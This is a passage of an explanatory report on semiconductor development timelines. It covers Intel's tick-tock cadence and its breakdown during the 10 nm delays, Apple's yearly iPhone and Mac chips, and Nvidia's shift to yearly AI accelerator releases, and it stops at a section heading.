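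Haswell changed more during development. According to Fudzilla, Borkar's group did not at first plan to make it a great mobile chip, because in 2008 Intel cared mostly about core performance. In mid-2011, while promoting thin laptops it called Ultrabooks, Intel said Haswell would lower its power target for laptop processors from 35–45 watts to 10–20. Haswell went on sale two years later, with versions from 84 watts for desktops down to 17 watts for Ultrabooks, and Intel was preparing a 4.5-watt version for tablets. Similarly, Weiss said managers had asked the Skylake team during the project to raise performance and cut battery use.

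So Intel could respond to the market in less than five years, at least where it could adapt a design already in progress. Counting Haswell's development from the Ultrabook announcement would give two years instead of five. But Intel could not always respond this quickly. AMD's Opteron had included a memory controller, the circuit that manages access to main memory, on the processor itself since 2003. Park estimates that AMD led in such features by "at least a year", but Merom still lacked an on-chip memory controller, and Intel's mainstream processors did not get one until Nehalem in November 2008.

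### The costs of one site per project

Park mainly blamed the rule of one site per project, rather than tick-tock itself, for the idle engineers early in a project and the shortages near its end. Moving engineers to a project that needed them often meant sending them to another region. One senior manager complained that the rule "does not allow the dynamic resource allocation". Borrowed engineers also tended to put their home site first. Another manager told Park that they "don't exactly work for me or my project".

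Competition between Intel's sites also contributed to the shortages near the end. Each site wanted to lead the next product, which brought credit, rewards and promotions. According to Park, this encouraged sites to promise a short schedule and a small team, then ask for several times as many people later, usually blaming unexpected risks or changes in the product. Intel had no common measure of engineering work for checking these estimates, so managers relied on the experience of senior engineers.

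Better coordination could matter as much as extra staff. One team sent its design for manufacture two months early but gained nothing, because the group responsible for the chip's package was not ready and the team could not run any tests for those two months.

Park proposed a systems department to define each project, divide the work among sites and help them share components. Park supported the proposal with more than fifty responses from Intel's architects and managers, but did not measure how many engineers were idle or for how long. The proposed arrangement finishes sooner in the thesis's comparison of schedules because Park assumed that a central team would shorten several stages. Park also scored the interactions between parts of a microprocessor project under both arrangements. The proposal reduced the number of strong interactions, but the total score fell only from 1,327 to 1,326.

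The schedules also assume that three projects start at the same time. This probably makes the idle periods look worse than they were, because Intel staggered its projects. Park estimates that architecture and early layout planning take about half of a typical project's development time. If Haifa began Sandy Bridge in 2005, a few architects could have done some of that work while most of their colleagues finished Merom, who could then have moved straight to detailed engineering. Haifa could still run short of people, as it did when Penryn had to start. Intel Free Press' *Interview Ron Friedman Leading Intel's Chip Design Across Cultures* suggests that Intel later tied its sites more closely together. By the time Sandy Bridge launched, the same manager was responsible for the microprocessor design teams in both California and Israel.

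## How Intel's tick-tock broke down while yearly launches went on

Intel launched new PC processors every year from 2014 to 2021, but for four of those years almost all of them used the microarchitecture introduced with Skylake in 2015. Tick-tock had stalled because Intel reached its 14 nm manufacturing node some months late and its 10 nm node about two and a half years late. It filled the gaps with refreshes of existing designs.

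### From two years per node to three

Under tick-tock, Intel aimed for a new node every two years. It launched its first 22 nm processor, Ivy Bridge, in April 2012, so the first 14 nm chip was due in spring 2014. According to bit-tech's *Intel confirms 10nm Cannonlake delay, tick-tock miss*, Intel admitted that the smaller transistors were causing yield problems. The first Broadwell chips, for tablets and very thin laptops, came out in September 2014, 29 months after Ivy Bridge. Most laptop versions followed in January 2015 and desktop versions in June.

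Desktop buyers therefore got Haswell again in 2014. Intel launched slightly faster versions in May, and then Devil's Canyon, a version for enthusiasts that carried heat away better and could run even faster.

In July 2015, a few weeks before Skylake's launch, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, announced that the next node, 10 nm, would be late too. AnandTech reported that Intel had moved volume production from late 2016 to the second half of 2017. Krzanich said the company's cadence was now "closer to two and a half years than two" (*Intel Slows Moore’s Law Pace As Enterprise Spending Tightens*, The Next Platform). Intel would fill the gap with Kaby Lake, a third 14 nm product outside the tick-tock plan. Krzanich said customers cared as much about a predictable schedule as about innovation (Burt, 2016, *Intel Moves Away From Tick-Tock Chip Production Cycle*). He still hoped to return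 to two years per node.

Intel dropped its "tick-tock" cadence in its annual report for 2015, published in early 2016. The previous annual report, reproduced in Intel's *Exhibit 99.1*, had still described it. Intel now said it would introduce a new node "approximately every two to three years". It expected to use 14 nm and 10 nm for longer "while meeting the yearly market cadence for product introductions". The new cycle had three steps: process, architecture, and optimization. Intel would move an existing design to a new node in the first year, introduce a new microarchitecture on that node in the second, and refine the result in the third.

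Intel kept the yearly release interval and let the interval between nodes grow. bit-tech's *Intel kills off the tick-tock development cycle* (2016) pointed out that Intel had set no firm dates for the three steps, so it could spend four or more years on a node without having to admit it had missed a target. Intel ended up launching new 14 nm PC processors for six and a half years.

### The launches, 2014 to 2021

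The table shows the month Intel launched the first PC processors in each main family. Since 2018 Intel has named its core designs separately from the chips that contain them. For example, Ice Lake is a chip, and Sunny Cove is the core inside it.

| Year | Product | Node | Microarchitecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Haswell Refresh (May) | 22 nm | Haswell |
| 2014 | Broadwell (September) | 14 nm | Haswell, shrunk |
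| 2015 | Skylake (August) | 14 nm | Skylake (new) |
| 2016 | Kaby Lake (August) | 14 nm | Skylake |
| 2017 | Coffee Lake (October) | 14 nm | Skylake |
| 2018 | Cannon Lake (May) | 10 nm | Skylake, shrunk |
| 2018 | Coffee Lake Refresh (October) | 14 nm | Skylake |
| 2019 | Ice Lake (August) | 10 nm | Sunny Cove (new) |
| 2019 | Comet Lake (August) | 14 nm | Skylake |
| 2020 | Tiger Lake (September) | 10 nm | Willow Cove (Sunny Cove with new caches) |
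| 2021 | Rocket Lake (March) | 14 nm | Sunny Cove, adapted |
| 2021 | Alder Lake (November) | 10 nm, renamed Intel 7 | Golden Cove (new) |

Cannon Lake hardly counts as a launch. Intel sold it in small numbers as a single dual-core laptop chip with the graphics switched off.

In the 67 months after Skylake, Intel launched five more desktop families, ending with Rocket Lake. That was about one every 13 months, roughly the same interval as under tick-tock. But new microarchitectures had come 27 months apart on average, and after Skylake laptop buyers waited 48 months for one and desktop buyers waited 67.

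The refreshes did make computers faster. Skylake's best ordinary desktop chip had four cores and a top speed of 4.2 GHz, and by 2020 Comet Lake offered ten cores and 5.3 GHz. But the roadmap table in *Intel's Architecture Day 2018* (Cutress, 2018) lists frequency as the only improvement for Kaby Lake, Coffee Lake and Coffee Lake Refresh. Much of the increase in frequency came from engineers improving the 14 nm manufacturing process while 10 nm was delayed. They later improved the 10 nm process too, and Intel (2020) described one improved version as nearly equal to a move to a whole new node.

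In an interview published in April 2018, Amir Faintuch, who ran platform engineering at Intel, said he had replaced tick-tock with a model called Multi-Wave, with many more variants of each chip. *Beyond Intel’s Tick-Tock Model Lies the Multi-Wave* (Kabir, 2018) quotes him as saying that this had "significantly cut the time it takes to bring products to market". That may well be true of the variants. Intel launched Kaby Lake 13 months after announcing it, and even if engineers had started some months earlier, that is far less than the five years a new microarchitecture took. As refreshes made up more of its launches, Intel's average development time would have fallen even if every new microarchitecture was taking longer.

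### Designs tied to one node

Intel could not simply make its next microarchitecture at 14 nm while the 10 nm process was late. Engineers build a chip's layout from one node's standard cells, follow that node's spacing rules and check the timing against models of its transistors, so moving to another node means repeating most of this physical design. The logic carries over more easily, but architects decide how much work a core can do per clock cycle, and how much memory to put beside it, by assuming transistors of a certain size and speed. On an older node the same core is larger and its signals travel farther, so some of it may need redesigning.

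In December 2018, Raja Koduri, Jim Keller and Murthy Renduchintala, senior engineers whom Intel had hired from other companies, discussed the problem with reporters. Tom's Hardware printed their answers in *Intel Unveils Sunny Cove, Gen11 Graphics, Xe Discrete GPU, 3D Stacking*. Koduri and Keller said Intel had "incredible IP", meaning reusable designs, but that all of it was tied to the 10 nm process. When something goes badly wrong with a process, Koduri said, "the whole pipeline clogs up". Renduchintala said Intel's 14 nm products could have been much better if its designs had not been "node-locked to 10nm".

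Koduri added that the problem had not been visible while everything was going well. In its annual report, Intel had listed its own factories as an advantage because they let it optimize performance and bring products to market sooner. Designing closely around one process was part of that advantage as long as the process was ready on time.

A chip can't launch until both its design and its node are ready. If the node is two years late, a design due at the same time as the node must wait two years. A design due a year later should have to wait only one year, and one due two years later not at all. By this reasoning, Intel should have caught up, with several designs launching close together once 10 nm worked.

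PC Gamer's *Intel ends "tick-tock" chip development model*, from March 2016, gives Intel's plan as Cannon Lake in 2017, Ice Lake in 2018 and Tiger Lake in 2019. Intel launched each of them a year late. The larger redesigns were also delayed by the same amount as each other. At Intel's average of 27 months between tocks, new microarchitectures would have followed Skylake in November 2017 and February 2020. Sunny Cove and Golden Cove arrived in August 2019 and November 2021, both 21 months behind that pace.

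Intel's designers don't seem to have slowed down, but the company did not recover the lost time. One reason may be that the later chips needed more than a working 10 nm process. Tiger Lake used an improved version, which the factories could develop only after learning from the earlier one. Intel may also have preferred to spread its new designs over several years, since PC makers wanted something new each year. By March 2021, Intel had "a number of designs ready and waiting" for a node, according to *Intel to Revive 'Tick-Tock' Model, Unquestioned CPU Leadership Performance in 2024/2025* (Cutress, 2021).

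Little's law assumes a steady flow, so it gives the wrong answer during such a stall. While finished designs waited for a factory, the number of unreleased programs rose even though Intel launched something every year. An outsider who counted only launches would have seen a 13-month interval and no sign of trouble. The warning signs were the repeated changes to one node's scheduled date and the growing gap between new microarchitectures.

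Nvidia's late GeForce FX had done much less damage, because the problems were mostly in that one chip. At Intel, every new design depended on the same late 10 nm process, so more design teams would only have produced more designs waiting for it.

### Sunny Cove, from plan to desktop

Before the July 2015 announcement, Intel had planned its first 10 nm chip for late 2016. A new microarchitecture on that node would normally have followed a year later, in late 2017. Intel's revised plan moved that microarchitecture, Ice Lake, to 2018. In April 2018, Intel postponed volume production at 10 nm again, to 2019.

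Intel first publicly named Sunny Cove in December 2018 and said Ice Lake would contain it. The core had larger caches than Skylake and new instructions, and Intel later said it did 18% more work per clock tick on average. It went on sale in thin laptops from August 2019. By then Intel had refined 14 nm so much that chips made on the new node could not match its clock speeds. Ice Lake chips reached at most 4.1 GHz, while the fastest Comet Lake chips for similar laptops, launched the same month, reached 4.9 GHz. For a program running on one core, Comet Lake's higher clock speed roughly cancelled out four years of design improvements. Intel sold both as tenth-generation Core processors.

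Intel never released Ice Lake for desktops. Instead, engineers adapted Ice Lake's Sunny Cove core to 14 nm as Cypress Cove, and Intel launched it in Rocket Lake in March 2021. The cores took up more room on the older node, so Rocket Lake had at most eight, two fewer than Comet Lake. Programs that could use all ten cores sometimes ran faster on Comet Lake. Less than eight months after Rocket Lake's launch, Intel replaced it with Alder Lake, its first 10 nm desktop processor.

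If Sunny Cove was meant to take about five years, like Intel's earlier tocks, work began around the end of 2012. The core then took almost seven years to reach laptops and more than eight to reach desktops. The start date is an estimate, and the architects probably revised the design while they waited. The yearly launches did not show that the newest desktop core in 2021 might be based on decisions from 2013 or 2014.

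Koduri and Keller's regrets suggest that Intel should have adapted the core to 14 nm earlier, but the choice would have been harder at the time. In July 2015 Intel thought 10 nm was about a year late, and moving a large design to another node might take two years, so waiting looked quicker. It looked quicker again when Intel announced a further delay in 2018. When delays are announced a little at a time, waiting can look sensible each time, even if the total delay is long enough to have justified the move.

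### Separating designs from nodes

At the December 2018 event, Koduri and Renduchintala promised that future microarchitectures would not depend on a particular process. Intel would make each new product on the best process available at the time. Renduchintala also wanted successive nodes to overlap for longer, so that engineers would have a fallback if the newer one was late. Koduri and Keller said AMD had been through the same change when it was struggling, and that customers "buy the product, not a transistor family".

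Rocket Lake was an early and costly case of this. A later case, in 2024, went better. Intel had planned to use a new node called 20A for some of its Arrow Lake desktop processors. In September it dropped 20A to concentrate on the next node, 18A, and relied on TSMC to make Arrow Lake's processor cores. The chips went on sale the following month. Intel could drop 20A so late only because it had spent years preparing versions for TSMC's process.

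A design that must work on two nodes can't take full advantage of either, and preparing it for both takes extra engineers. Being able to switch nodes also helps only if a company has another good process to turn to. In 2018 TSMC was overtaking Intel with its 7 nm node, so companies that bought from TSMC, including AMD, gained while Intel waited. But if TSMC's newest node were badly late, its customers would have trouble finding an equal elsewhere, and Apple, AMD and Nvidia could all be delayed at once.

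### The promise to revive tick-tock

In March 2021 Pat Gelsinger, who had recently returned to Intel as chief executive, said the company would bring back tick-tock, improving its manufacturing process every year and regularly introducing new microarchitectures. According to Cutress, Gelsinger said Intel's processor roadmaps were already "baked in" for 2021 through 2023, and aimed for "unquestioned" leadership in 2024 or 2025. A new chief executive's changes to Intel's processors would therefore take about three years to have much effect, which agrees with other estimates of development time.

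Intel then launched a PC family every year but no longer alternated between a new process and a new core design. For desktops, it released Raptor Lake in 2022 and a refresh of it in 2023, both on Intel 7, the renamed 10 nm process. Meteor Lake, which Gelsinger had promised for 2023, arrived that December for laptops only. It combined a new node, a revised core and a new way of assembling a processor from several smaller pieces of silicon, or tiles. Intel had designed tick-tock to avoid making so many changes at once. In 2024 Intel introduced a new core, Lion Cove, in Arrow Lake and in a laptop chip called Lunar Lake, but had TSMC manufacture the core.

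Intel returned to its own newest node, 18A, with Panther Lake, which it launched for laptops in January 2026. The 18A process introduced a new type of transistor and moved the power wiring to the back of the chip. The main core, Cougar Cove, was a modest revision of Lion Cove, so the launch resembled a tick. The next family, Nova Lake, will have a larger redesign on 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. That would be close to a tock, though Intel doesn't call it one.

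18A-P also offers a less ambitious way to separate designs from nodes. Roach (2026), in *Intel's performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production*, calls it a drop-in upgrade that gives 9% more performance at the same power. Intel says it is fully compatible with 18A designs, so a team can move a chip to it without redrawing the layout. If 18A-P is late, the team can still make the chip on 18A, but it has no such fallback if 18A itself is late.

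### Intel's roadmap in late 2026

By July 2026 Intel was making several products on 18A, including Clearwater Forest, its first server processor on the node. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in 2025, said yields were ahead of expectations (Kovar, 2026, *Intel CEO*). In November Tan announced the first outside customer for the technology. The unnamed company will use 18A-P, which Intel had been making in small trial batches since June (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Intel did not explain how this deal differed from one in August, when the Japanese chip designer Socionext said it would use the same process.

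The roadmap now looks like this:

| Product | Market | Node | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panther Lake | Laptops | 18A | Launched January 2026 |
| Clearwater Forest | Servers | 18A | Launched by July 2026 |
| Nova Lake | Desktops, then other PCs | 18A-P | 2027 |
| Diamond Rapids | Servers | 18A-P | 2027 |
| Coral Rapids | Servers | 14A | 2028 |

The dates for unreleased chips come from PCWPlus' *Az Intel a Nova Lake-kel térne vissza a felsőkategóriás asztali CPU-k közé*, a Hungarian report on Intel's October call with investors. On that call Intel admitted that it lacked a competitive high-end desktop processor, and it wants Nova Lake to be one. Intel had not met Gelsinger's target of unquestioned leadership by 2025, at least on desktops.

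Tan told investors that Nova Lake was ahead of schedule, but did not make clear which schedule he meant. In 2025 Intel had said it would launch the family in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Core Ultra 400 'Nova Lake' launch schedule leaks out*, from September 2026, reports a leaked plan with mass production in the last quarter of 2026 and the first chips on sale in early 2027. *Intel Roadmap Leak Reveals Nova Lake Branding And 52-Core Flagship Delay* (Killian, 2026) describes an earlier leak that pointed to a later date for the 52-core version. Nova Lake could be ahead of a revised internal schedule and still be later than Intel first told the public. An early 2027 launch would come more than two years after Arrow Lake's.

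Demand also affects what Intel makes. Blackwood (2026), in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, reports that Intel's data center and AI revenue rose 78% in a year while PC revenue fell, and that Intel expects the PC slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027. Intel plans to shift some capacity from Panther Lake to server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms Nova Lake will use advanced 18A-P node*. PC buyers may therefore find a chip hard to get even when its design and node are ready.

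Intel's next PC family, its next server family and its new outside customer all depend on 18A-P, so a serious problem there would delay all three. The node after it, 14A, is still in development. In July Tan said 14A had fewer defects than 18A had at the same stage, and in October Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit. Coral Rapids is due on 14A in 2028, and Tan says the server generation after it could overtake AMD's.

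## Apple's annual processors, begun three or four years ahead

Apple designs the processors for its phones and computers and pays other companies, now mainly TSMC, to make them. It has put a new one into the iPhone every year since 2010, almost always in September.

| Chip | First iPhone | On sale | Months since the last | Process node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | iPhone 4 | June 2010 | | 45 nm |
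| A5 | iPhone 4S | October 2011 | 16 | 45 nm |
| A6 | iPhone 5 | September 2012 | 11 | 32 nm |
| A7 | iPhone 5s | September 2013 | 12 | 28 nm |
| A8 | iPhone 6 | September 2014 | 12 | 20 nm |
| A9 | iPhone 6s | September 2015 | 12 | 16 or 14 nm |
| A10 | iPhone 7 | September 2016 | 12 | 16 nm |
| A11 | iPhone 8 | September 2017 | 12 | 10 nm |
| A12 | iPhone XS | September 2018 | 12 | 7 nm |
| A13 | iPhone 11 | September 2019 | 12 | 7 nm |
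| A14 | iPhone 12 | October 2020 | 13 | 5 nm |
| A15 | iPhone 13 | September 2021 | 11 | 5 nm |
| A16 | iPhone 14 Pro | September 2022 | 12 | 4 nm (an improved 5 nm) |
| A17 Pro | iPhone 15 Pro | September 2023 | 12 | 3 nm |
| A18 | iPhone 16 | September 2024 | 12 | 3 nm |
| A19 | iPhone 17 | September 2025 | 12 | 3 nm |
| A20 Pro | iPhone 18 Pro | September 2026 | 12 | 2 nm |

The sixteen release intervals average just over 12 months, and since 2012 each has been 11 to 13 months. According to Apple (2026), the newest chip, the A20 Pro, has 50% more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro and up to 40% faster graphics.

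New nodes have become less frequent. From 2012 to 2018 Apple moved to a smaller node in six years out of seven, but its moves to 3 nm and 2 nm came three years apart. In CNBC's *Apple executives Johny Srouji and John Ternus speak* (2023), Srouji, who joined Apple in 2008 to build up its chip team, agreed that each generation of manufacturing takes longer because it is harder, but argued that Apple could still advance quickly by fitting its chips closely to its own products. Like Intel with its refreshes, Apple has kept to a yearly interval while using each node for longer, though it has usually changed more of the design each time than Intel did.

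### Three years or four

In September 2017, just after Apple announced the A11, Srouji told Mashable that Apple's architects start by looking three years ahead. AppleInsider's *A11 Bionic processor in iPhone 8, iPhone X contains first Apple-designed GPU* described the chip as three years in development. Six years later, AppleInsider's summary of the CNBC interview said that development starts four years before release. The two reports suggest that Apple's programs had become a third longer.

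According to *CNBC Interview*, a machine-made transcript, Srouji said the silicon, hardware and software teams could "define the chips three, four years ahead of time". AppleInsider's summary mentioned only four years, but three years is the figure he gave in 2017.

Both figures seem to start from the chip's first definition. Srouji gave no end point either time, but he presumably meant the product's release. A phone is released slightly after volume production of its chip begins, because Apple needs millions of phones ready for the first weeks of sales. The figures are therefore close to development time as defined here, but perhaps a few months too long.

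Apple's programs probably did lengthen over a longer period, because Apple took on more of the design work. When Srouji arrived in March 2008, the chip team had 40 to 50 engineers. The iPhone 4 went on sale 27 months later with the A4, so if Apple began the chip after Srouji arrived, it took a little over two years. By then the team had grown to a couple of hundred. But the A4 used licensed processor and graphics designs. Srouji told CNBC that Apple then replaced licensed blocks one at a time with its own, and that it now employs thousands of chip engineers. The A11 was the first chip for which Apple designed the graphics processor itself.

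### The A11's neural engine

The A11 also introduced the neural engine, a block of circuits that runs neural networks using less power than a general-purpose processor. It could perform up to 600 billion operations a second, and the iPhone X used it for Face ID, which unlocks the phone when it recognises the owner's face. Srouji called the neural engine "a bet we made three years ahead".

Three years before the A11 went on sale, Apple had just released the iPhone 6 with the A8. The table shows four consecutive chips, assuming that each chip's development took three years and ended when its phone went on sale. Each column runs from one September to the next.

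| Chip | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A9 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | On sale | On sale | On sale |
| A10 | | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | On sale | On sale |
| A11 | | | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | On sale |
| A12 | | | | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |

In the year after the iPhone 6 launch, Apple therefore had three unreleased phone chips in progress. If the programs followed the usual order of work, architects were defining the A11 while other engineers wrote and checked the logic of the A10, and the A9 went through final layout, first silicon and production ramp. Dividing the 36-month development time by the 12-month release interval gives the same number (N = L / C = 36 / 12 = 3). With four-year programs, Apple would have had four chips in progress, because work on the A12 would have started in September 2014.

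Apple had to commit to the A11's neural engine long before it could know how much phone software would use it. The decision proved successful, and Apple later put neural engines into its Mac chips too. But companies are more likely to discuss guesses that succeed, so this example is weak evidence of how often Apple guesses right three years ahead.

If the A20 Pro took three to four years to develop, Apple defined it between September 2022 and September 2023, so it may be the first iPhone chip that Apple defined after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It has 32 neural-engine cores, which Apple says double the AI processing power of the A19 Pro. This is weak evidence that Apple was responding to ChatGPT, because the A19 Pro already had extra circuits for neural networks in its graphics cores and went on sale only 34 months after ChatGPT appeared. Apple either planned those circuits before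 ChatGPT or added them to a program already under way.

### A fixed date with changing features

Apple always announces new iPhones in September, according to TidBITS's *iPhone 18 Pro Gets A20 Pro and Variable Aperture Camera*. It has done so for its main phones every year since 2012 except 2020, when the pandemic disrupted production and delayed them by a month. The camera, the case, the operating system and the Christmas sales all depend on the same date, so a late processor would hold up Apple's most important product.

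When the pandemic began in 2020, Srouji's team was validating the M1, Apple's first processor for the Mac, and could no longer gather in the laboratories to inspect it. MacRumors' *Apple's Johny Srouji Gives Rare Media Interview* retells a Wall Street Journal report that the team set up cameras to examine the chips remotely and avoid delays. The M1 went on sale that November, so Apple had working samples to test at least eight months before launch.

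Because the launch date is fixed and manufacturing time is hard to shorten, Apple can mainly adjust what goes into the chip. A phone processor consists of many blocks, including the processor cores, the graphics, the neural engine and the circuits that handle camera images. If a block isn't ready when the design has to be final, engineers can use the previous year's version and hold the new one for the next chip. Finishing a block three weeks late may therefore delay its release by a year. Nvidia faced the same kind of delay when it missed a PC season in the 1990s, but for half as long.

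Features can also be added late in a chip's development. Srouji told Mashable that if another team asked for something outside the original plan, his engineers had to deliver it instead of promising it for five years later. Phil Schiller, then Apple's head of marketing, said in the same interview that the chip team had sometimes delivered on a different schedule from the one it had followed for years.

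One such change involved the first iPad Pro. *The Most Important Apple Executive You've Never Heard Of* (Stone, Satariano and Ackerman, 2016) reports that Apple moved its release from spring to autumn 2015 because parts of the hardware, software and stylus were late. The delay gave most engineers more time, but Srouji's team had less because the A8X, the chip planned for the iPad Pro, would have been a year old by then. Srouji therefore put engineers on a crash program to bring the next tablet chip, the A9X, forward by half a year, according to iClarified's *Apple's Chief Chipmaker Johny Srouji Profiled*.

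Half a year is a large saving on a program of about three years. But the A9X used the same processor cores as the A9, which went into phones that September, so much of the hardest work was already scheduled for 2015. Apple could hurry a larger version of a chip it was about to finish, but that doesn't mean it could have developed the cores any faster.

In autumn 2026 Apple introduced only the Pro models and a folding phone, and the regular iPhone 18 will reportedly follow in spring 2027, according to Thurrott's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Are Coming on September 18*. The A20 Pro still had to be ready by September. If Apple keeps launching phones in spring and gives them their own chip, a feature that isn't ready for the autumn chip might be delayed by only six months.

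### The A16's graphics

Apple reportedly had to drop a new graphics design for the A16, the processor in the iPhone 14 Pro. According to Wayne Ma's article *At Apple, a War for Chip Talent Intensifies* (The Information, December 2022), Apple had planned a large improvement in graphics, but early prototypes used more power than software simulations had predicted, which could have made the phone too hot and shortened its battery life. Apple found the problem late and based the graphics processor largely on the one in the previous year's phones. The iPhone 14 Pro still went on sale in September 2022.

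The planned features included ray tracing, which calculates realistic light and reflections in games, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 14 Pro Faced 'Unprecedented' Setback* (2022). Apple reorganised its graphics team afterwards and moved some managers off the project.

All of this depends on unnamed sources. Ma cited two people with direct knowledge for the concerns about heat and battery life, and four people familiar with the matter for the return to the older design. They also called the mistake unprecedented in the chip group's history. MacRumors and other outlets only summarised Ma's report, so their articles aren't separate confirmation.

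The public evidence is consistent with the report, however. Independent tests found only small gains in graphics performance from the A15 to the A16. Engadget's *Apple's 'unprecedented' engineering snafu reportedly spoiled plans* notes that at the launch Apple said little about the graphics beyond a 50% increase in memory bandwidth. The A17 Pro arrived a year later with a new graphics design and ray tracing. Apple could have planned this from the start, but the timing is also what one would expect if ray tracing had missed the previous year's chip, as reported.

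According to Ma's article, the setback came in 2021, which would be 8 to 20 months before the phones went on sale. In a three-year program, Apple would have been 16 to 28 months in, late enough to have prototypes but early enough to change the layout and manufacture the chip again. TSMC's 4 nm process, used for the A16, probably helped because it was compatible with designs for 5 nm, the A15's node. Intel's engineers had no such easy fallback when 10 nm was late.

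Customers got a new chip after the usual twelve months but waited two years for a new graphics design. Apple limited the damage by moving the dropped features into the next year's program. A year later, Srouji told CNBC, without mentioning the A16, that silicon design was "unforgiving" and that finding a bug late was extremely painful.

### Mac processors on a looser schedule

In 2020, Apple began replacing Intel's processors in the Mac with its own M-series chips, which have had no fixed release month. The table lists the basic version of each generation alongside the phone chip with the most similar core designs.

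| Chip | First product | On sale | Months since the last | Closest phone chip | Phone chip on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Macs | November 2020 | | A14 | October 2020 |
| M2 | MacBook Pro | June 2022 | 19 | A15 | September 2021 |
| M3 | Macs | November 2023 | 17 | A17 Pro | September 2023 |
| M4 | iPad Pro | May 2024 | 6 | A18 | September 2024 |
| M5 | MacBook Pro and iPad Pro | October 2025 | 17 | A19 | September 2025 |
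| M6 | Mac mini | September 2026 | 11 | A20 Pro | September 2026 |

The intervals range from 6 to 19 months and average 14. The shortest occurred because Apple launched the M4 in a tablet before bringing it to Macs in November 2024. For Macs alone, the intervals are 19, 17, 12, 11 and 11 months. The Mac has therefore had a new chip generation about once a year since 2023, though the month has varied.

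Srouji told CNBC that Apple built an architecture for the iPhone and then scaled it up for the iPad and the Mac so that it could reuse parts across products. Apple executives were still describing this as an advantage in Hindustan Times' *‘A historical rewind’ is reshaping Apple’s silicon strategy* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Apple A20 Pro powers iPhone Duo, 18 Pro* reports that the A20 Pro and M6 both have two neural engines and new processor and graphics cores. Apple also uses ideas from the Mac in the phone. In the A20 Pro, it put the memory beside the processor instead of in the path of the processor's heat, an arrangement it took from the M-series.

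Charlton (2026) writes in *iPhone 18 Pro* that the phone chip normally comes first but that the order reversed in 2026. Apple did announce the M6 first, on 25 August, and the A20 Pro on 9 September. But the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale on 18 September, four days before the Mac mini, which Apple lists as available from 22 September. The M4 is a clearer exception because it went on sale four months before the A18.

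Apple's phone and M-series chips share core designs, so adding their launches together exaggerates how much Apple develops from scratch. Srouji counted eleven M-series chips in three years, or one every 3.3 months, but they belonged to only three generations, and the larger versions in each generation mostly contained more copies of the same cores. If each of the eleven had been a separate program lasting three and a half years, Apple would have had about 13 in progress at once, by Little's law, before counting any phone chips.

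Those larger versions come later and less regularly. Apple introduced the M5 Pro and M5 Max in March 2026, about five months after the M5 (Apple, 2026). The M5 Ultra, which joins two M5 Max chips, followed in September, 18 months after the M3 Ultra. Apple never released an M4 Ultra, and it compares the M5 Ultra with the M3 Ultra (Apple, 2026). The M5 Ultra and the M6 went on sale on the same day, so Apple's most powerful desktop had an older core design than the Mac mini.

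## Nvidia's yearly AI accelerators since 2023

In 2023 Nvidia adopted a yearly release interval, like Apple's, for its AI accelerators, the chips companies use to train and run large AI models. Some years earlier it had promised its biggest customers a launch every two years, according to The Next Platform.

Nvidia's move to yearly releases first appeared in October 2023, in its *Investor Presentation* (2023), on a slide headed "From Two-Year Rhythm to One-Year Rhythm". The slide listed the A100 in 2021, the H100 in 2023, the H200 and B100 in 2024 and an "X100" in 2025. A spokesperson told CRN that X100 was only a placeholder name (*Nvidia AI Chip Releases Move To 'One-Year Rhythm' With H100 Successors*).

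Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, confirmed the plan on an earnings call in May 2024. Manufacturing Dive quoted him as saying "after Blackwell, there's another chip, and we are on a one-year rhythm". The Hindu reported that Nvidia would "design new AI chips every year instead of once every two years". But Huang was talking about how often Nvidia would launch chips, and did not say how long each one takes to design.

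### From Ampere to Feynman

The table lists Nvidia's main data center accelerators since 2020. Nvidia often gives only the quarter in which volume shipments began, so the table uses the middle month of that quarter for the H200, Blackwell and Rubin. For Blackwell Ultra, it uses the month when the first rack reached a customer.

| Product | Kind | Launch event | Volume shipments | Months since the last |
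|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | New architecture | May 2020 | May 2020 | |
| Hopper (H100) | New architecture | March 2022 | October 2022 | 29 |
| H200 | Refresh of Hopper | November 2023 | About June 2024 | 20 |
| Blackwell | New architecture | March 2024 | About December 2024 | 6 |
| Blackwell Ultra | Refresh of Blackwell | March 2025 | About July 2025 | 7 |
| Rubin | New architecture | January 2026 | About September 2026 | 14 |
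| Rubin Ultra | Refresh of Rubin, in a new rack | On the roadmap since June 2024 | Planned for 2027 | |
| Feynman | New architecture | On the roadmap since March 2025 | Planned for 2028 | |

After the H100, Nvidia began shipping four more products in 47 months, ending with Rubin. The intervals averaged 12 months but ranged from 6 to 20.

New architectures came 29, 26 and 21 months apart, an average of 25. Most of the recent shortening comes from Blackwell reaching volume about a quarter later than planned, which lengthened the interval before it and shortened the one after. Without the delay, the last two intervals would have been 23 and 24 months. The delay did not affect the launch events, which were 22, 24 and 22 months apart.

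Nvidia still introduces a new architecture about every two years, and its releases are yearly because of the refreshes in between. It had released a refresh before. In November 2020 it announced a version of the A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 40. The H200 similarly kept the Hopper architecture of the H100 but replaced its 80 gigabytes of memory with 141 gigabytes of faster memory. Nvidia left the larger A100 off its slide. Counting it would cut the average interval between releases from the first A100 to the H100 from 29 months to about 15, close to the 12 months since.

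Later refreshes have been more ambitious. TechSpot described Blackwell Ultra as a "mid-cycle refresh" with up to 288 gigabytes of memory and, by unofficial estimates, 50% more performance. Rubin is a larger step. According to GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap*, Huang said in March 2025 that a rack of Rubin chips would be three times as fast as one of Blackwell Ultra chips.

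Nvidia may have promised more than this in its 2023 slide. The change of letter suggests that the X100 was to be a new architecture, planned for the year after Blackwell. By June 2024 the plan had changed. King and Savov (2024) reported in *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026* that Huang had announced Blackwell Ultra for 2025 and Rubin for 2026.

### How long one accelerator takes

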